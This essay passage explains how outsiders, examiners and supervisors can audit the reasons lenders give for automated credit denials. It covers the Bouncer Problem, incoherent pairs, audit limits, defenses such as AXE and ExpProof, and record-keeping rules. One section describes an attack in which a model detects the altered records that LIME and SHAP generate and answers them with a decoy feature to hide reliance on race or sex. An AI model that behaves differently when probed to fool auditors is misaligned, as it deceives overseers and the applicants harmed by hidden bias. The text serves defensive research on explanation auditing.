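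The woman in the invented loan case can compare the letter with her own records. If it lists late payments and she has always paid on time, she has found an error in her file. She can also see whether the letter contradicts the decision, as the favorable score sent to CK did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

An outsider cannot see whether the reasons given for a decision are the real ones. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives another reason. The paper proves that nobody can detect the lie from a single explanation if the false reason fits both the person and the decision.

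A provider can make the real decision with a model that uses a feature it wants to hide. It can then build a second model that ignores this feature but reaches the same decision about this one person, and explain the second model instead. Many such models exist, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only permitted features give that person the same decision.

A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions. The provider can delete each question about the hidden feature and keep the branch the person took. Suppose a lender approves anyone with fewer than three late payments, and refuses people with three or more only if they are over 60. It refuses a 64-year-old with three late payments. Without the age question, her branch becomes "refuse anyone with three or more late payments." She can confirm that she paid late three times and that this rule would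 refuse her, but she has no way to learn that a 35-year-old with the same record would get the loan.

Even a truthful explanation may not be enough for a reader to judge whether the decision was lawful. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a fictional bank's credit decisions and asked whether the explanations complied with the GDPR. The explanations included SHAP values, examples of similar applicants who would have received the opposite decision, and if-then rules. Nine experts answered a questionnaire as the bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

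The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, so State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The experts tended to judge an explanation by whether it would help the customer exercise her rights, such as contesting the decision. Nine people are too few to represent the legal profession. The study also assumed that the explanations were faithful to the model, which favored the bank.

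### Many explanations

The 64-year-old could expose the lender by comparing her application and decision with the 35-year-old's. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. They prove that a fixed model has such a pair if and only if its decisions depend on a hidden feature. Finding one pair therefore proves that the model uses a hidden feature, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

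To find out how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 people and replaced each person's hidden features with those of each of the other 49. Replacing all four features changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, compared with 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

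If a share p of pairs is incoherent, a tester who wants a 99% chance of finding one needs n pairs, where

$$1-(1-p)^n\ge 0.99$$

Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that 160 pairs are needed for all four features and 2,555 for sex and marital status. The formula gives only about 107 and 1,700 for their average rates, so their estimates look somewhat high. Either way, one applicant could not collect enough pairs, though a consumer group might.

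Real pairs would be harder to find than these artificial ones. Two applicants rarely match on 20 features, and an applicant can't lawfully invent an age or a job to create a match. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a cutoff that changed between the two applications.

The argument also assumes that an explanation states a rule that holds for everyone, which a US notice does not do. A lender that lists "late payments" can approve someone else with just as many if the rest of his file is stronger. To show that the lender used her age, the 64-year-old would have to find someone who matches her on everything else the lender scores, including features that her letter does not list.

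In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether a group of applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received can estimate how often the explanations are wrong. They treat each explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions for people similar to the applicant. The group can test an applicant's rule only if the rule also covers other members.

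The more features a rule restricts, the fewer people it covers. If a rule sets a range on each of 20 unrelated features, and each range includes half of all applicants, the rule covers about one applicant in a million (0.5²⁰). The real share would be larger because credit features are related. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an audit needs more cases as the share covered by each explanation shrinks. They conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations of typical modern models.

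That conclusion concerns the overall error rate, so a group could still find an incoherent pair by chance. Passing the audit would not be enough to establish trust, because explanations can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways. The proof does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a group of similar people nor a rule that should hold for them. A reader of many SHAP-based letters therefore has no obvious prediction to test.

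### Running the model

An examiner who can run the model can change only the age on thousands of records, creating the matched pairs that applicants cannot. The examiner can also test a stated reason directly. In the invented case, lowering card use from 82% to 45% should raise the score by 14 points if card use does not interact with other features. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations reduced the number of queries an audit needs. The reduction varied greatly with the type of explanation, and the paper left audits with incorrect explanations to later research.

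An examiner with query access cannot be sure that the model being queried is the one that refused the applicant. The model may also detect test inputs and handle them differently. An attack by Slack and colleagues uses this method to hide a model's reliance on race or sex. A detector inside the model identifies the altered records that LIME and SHAP create, and the model decides those records using a harmless decoy feature. Three later studies tested defenses against this attack.

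In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on data about US criminal defendants. SHAP began to fail with fairly poor detectors but got worse only gradually as the detectors improved. LIME failed only with better detectors, but abruptly. They multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, hoping that the product would fail as late as LIME and as gradually as SHAP.

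Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested AXE, a way of scoring explanations, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. To score an explanation of a decision about one person, AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest and finds the real people most similar to that person on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. AXE never uses altered records, so a detector that looks for them will find none.

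The team manipulated ten models and wrote competing explanations for each by hand, some naming the protected feature and others a decoy. For a credit model built to fool LIME, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. Two older scores, which measure how much the output changes when someone alters important or unimportant features, were often better for a decoy than for the true explanation.

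Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, produced new explanations from recorded inputs and outputs, without running the model again. They fit one formula to all the recorded decisions while hiding random features from it:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

Here C(x) is the system's output for record x, J is the set of features left visible, and G is the starting estimate when nothing is visible. F converts the total into a probability. $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of feature j, or how much the estimate should change once someone learns its value.

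| Method | Access needed | Result against the attack | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME × SHAP | New runs of the model | Accuracy above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then a gradual decline | A detector built for the combined method; ordinary explanation quality |
| AXE | Recorded inputs and outputs | Preferred the true explanation for 10 of 10 models; the older scores failed for 3 and 7 | Any other attack |
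| Rule of Thumb | Recorded inputs and outputs | Ranked the protected feature first in over 89% of cases in all 10 experiments, and in 100% in six; SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5%, with one exception | Any other attack |

The combined method offers the weakest protection. Chauhan and colleagues plotted LIME's altered records against real ones, and the two were easy to tell apart, so an attacker could probably build a detector that defeats it. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect, because two negative values give a positive product. A lender needs the direction to keep favorable facts out of a denial letter.

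AXE and Rule of Thumb did much better, but the test suited them. The manipulated models decided real cases by the protected feature alone, so that feature predicted the decisions almost perfectly. A lender is more likely to use a model in which a suspect feature is one of many influences. None of the three studies tested a lender that picks a flattering method, regroups a feature or explains a different model.

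Like FinRegLab's nearest-neighbor test, both methods can also rank a feature high when the model ignores it but uses a correlated feature. A high rank gives an investigator a reason to look further, but it is not enough evidence for the lender to put the feature in an adverse action notice.

Recorded decisions are still useful when they are all the law gives a regulator. *Rule of Thumb* reads Article 74 of the EU's AI Act as giving regulators test data and outputs, but not always the ability to run a system on new inputs. Auditors who can't do this often train a stand-in model to copy the recorded outputs and then explain the stand-in.

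The team repeated an earlier audit of Amazon's product rankings to show how fragile this is. Five stand-ins predicted the rankings with 69% to 72% accuracy, but the features SHAP ranked highest varied between them. A company could therefore dispute the audit by training another stand-in. The Rule of Thumb formula partly avoids this problem because its importances come directly from it. But it is also a simple model fitted to recorded outputs, so a company could dispute its form too.

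### Data and code

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is to give auditors much fuller access, either to the model's specification and parameters or to its training data. An examiner with the lender's code and data can recompute the reasons for a past denial and compare them with those in the letter. This would show whether the lender explained last year's model or grouped ages into bands only for the explanation software. The examiner can also look for a detector in the code, although a neural network may have learned the same behavior without a separate detector.

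The examiner can also repeat the calculation with other reasonable settings. If the age of the car tops the list under four reference profiles and disappears only under the one the lender uses, the lender should have to justify its choice. But the code does not determine which profile is right or show what the developer intended.

### Proof without disclosure

A lender may refuse to show its code to applicants or researchers because the model is a trade secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an applicant check how the lender computed an explanation without seeing the model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

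The process has five steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's internal numbers but makes it impossible to replace them later without detection. The bank also commits to a secret random number, and it either publishes or commits to the settings of its explanation software.
2. The customer submits her record along with a random number of her own.
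3. The bank combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate the altered records that LIME needs. Neither side can steer which records come up.
4. The bank runs the model on these records, fits LIME's linear formula and sends the customer the decision and the highest-ranked features.
5. The bank attaches a proof that it generated the altered records correctly, ran the committed model on them and fitted the formula properly. The customer's software checks the proof.

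Repeating the whole calculation inside a proof would be very slow, so the bank proves only that its formula is close to the best possible one. For LIME's fitting problem, anyone can calculate a lower bound g on the smallest achievable error l(w\*). If the bank's formula w has error l(w), then

$$l(w)-l(w^*)\le l(w)-g$$

The customer's software does not need to know the best formula. It only has to confirm that the right-hand side is tiny.

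In tests on three public datasets with 14 to 23 features, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes in size. At that speed, one server would need 75 hours to produce proofs for 3,000 denials. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, so proofs for a commercial model would probably take more time and storage.

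Yadav and colleagues also built a variant for applicants who are far from the cutoff. If every altered record near an applicant gets the same decision as she did, LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. The variant finds the nearest record with the opposite decision and explains the model's behavior around that record. Its proofs took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 for ordinary LIME with the same type of sampling.

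The commitment prevents some of the manipulation described earlier. The bank cannot explain a model other than the one that made the decision, and it cannot choose a new method for each applicant.

But the proof shows only that the bank ran LIME as specified. In the FinRegLab tests on complex models, the features LIME chose did little better than random ones, and a proof would not have improved them. A bank can also commit to a model trained to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. They treat faithfulness and resistance to such attacks as separate conditions for trusting an explanation.

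The proof also does not cover the letter itself, including the choice of the words "length of employment" and the citation of a policy paragraph. A bank could extend the proof to show that software had looked up the right row in a table of reasons, but someone would still have to read that row and decide whether the clause applies. The customer also needs to know which record the bank used. In lending, much of the record comes from a credit bureau, so she would have to get that data before she could detect an error in it.

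### What supervisors could require

Bank supervisors can often demand access that applicants and researchers cannot. In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues reviewed how supervisors handle models that are hard to explain. Few national authorities had detailed rules on model risk. Most of those rules did not mention explainability but called for it indirectly, by requiring banks to document a model's logic and limits, have independent staff validate it, and monitor its performance.

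Models from outside vendors make these duties harder to meet. The paper cites a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must fully understand a vendor's model before treating it as fit for purpose. The US guidance the paper reviewed let banks rely more on tests of how a vendor's model behaves, but regulators have since replaced that guidance.

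Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks combine several explanation methods for complex models, justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and keep records that let supervisors assess why a model made specific predictions. They would also let banks use some models that fall slightly short of explainability standards if the models perform much better and the bank adds safeguards such as repeated testing and human oversight.

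Using several explanation methods could help a bank's staff notice a problem, but it also gives the bank more lists of reasons to choose from. A supervisor could prevent this by making the bank choose the method for its letters in advance and keep the results of the others. A US lender exempt from model-risk standards would still have to give each applicant accurate reasons under Regulation B.

Records that help a supervisor assess a prediction may not be enough to recompute a notice. Regulation B already requires creditors to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months, but it does not mention model versions or explanation settings. An examiner would need the following to repeat the whole calculation.

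| Record | What the examiner can check with it |
|---|---|
| The applicant's data, both as received and as the model used it | Whether the lender changed or regrouped a feature |
| The exact model version, the score and the cutoff | Whether the explained model made the decision |
| Any later decision by a loan officer | Whether the notice explains the step at which the application failed |
| The explanation software, its settings and any random seed | Whether the attributions come out the same |
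| The reference profile or reference applicants | Whether the comparison suits the question, and how much the list depends on it |
| The rules for grouping features and cutting the list | Whether a factor dropped out because of how the lender split or merged it |
| The table of reasons and clauses, or the language model's version, prompt and output | Whether the wording matches the attributions and the clause was in force |
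| The letter as sent | Whether the applicant received the reasons that the software produced |

The lender could also file a digital fingerprint of its model and settings with the supervisor before using them. Like the commitment in *ExpProof*, the fingerprint would stop the lender from swapping in a cleaner model after a complaint. This would require almost no computation, because a supervisor who can inspect the model in confidence does not need the slow zero-knowledge proof.

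If the recomputed reasons differ from those in the letter, the lender has to explain the difference. If they match, the examiner knows that the lender followed its own procedure, but still has to judge whether that procedure finds the principal reasons. That judgment takes expertise, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will have to train their staff to understand what banks submit.
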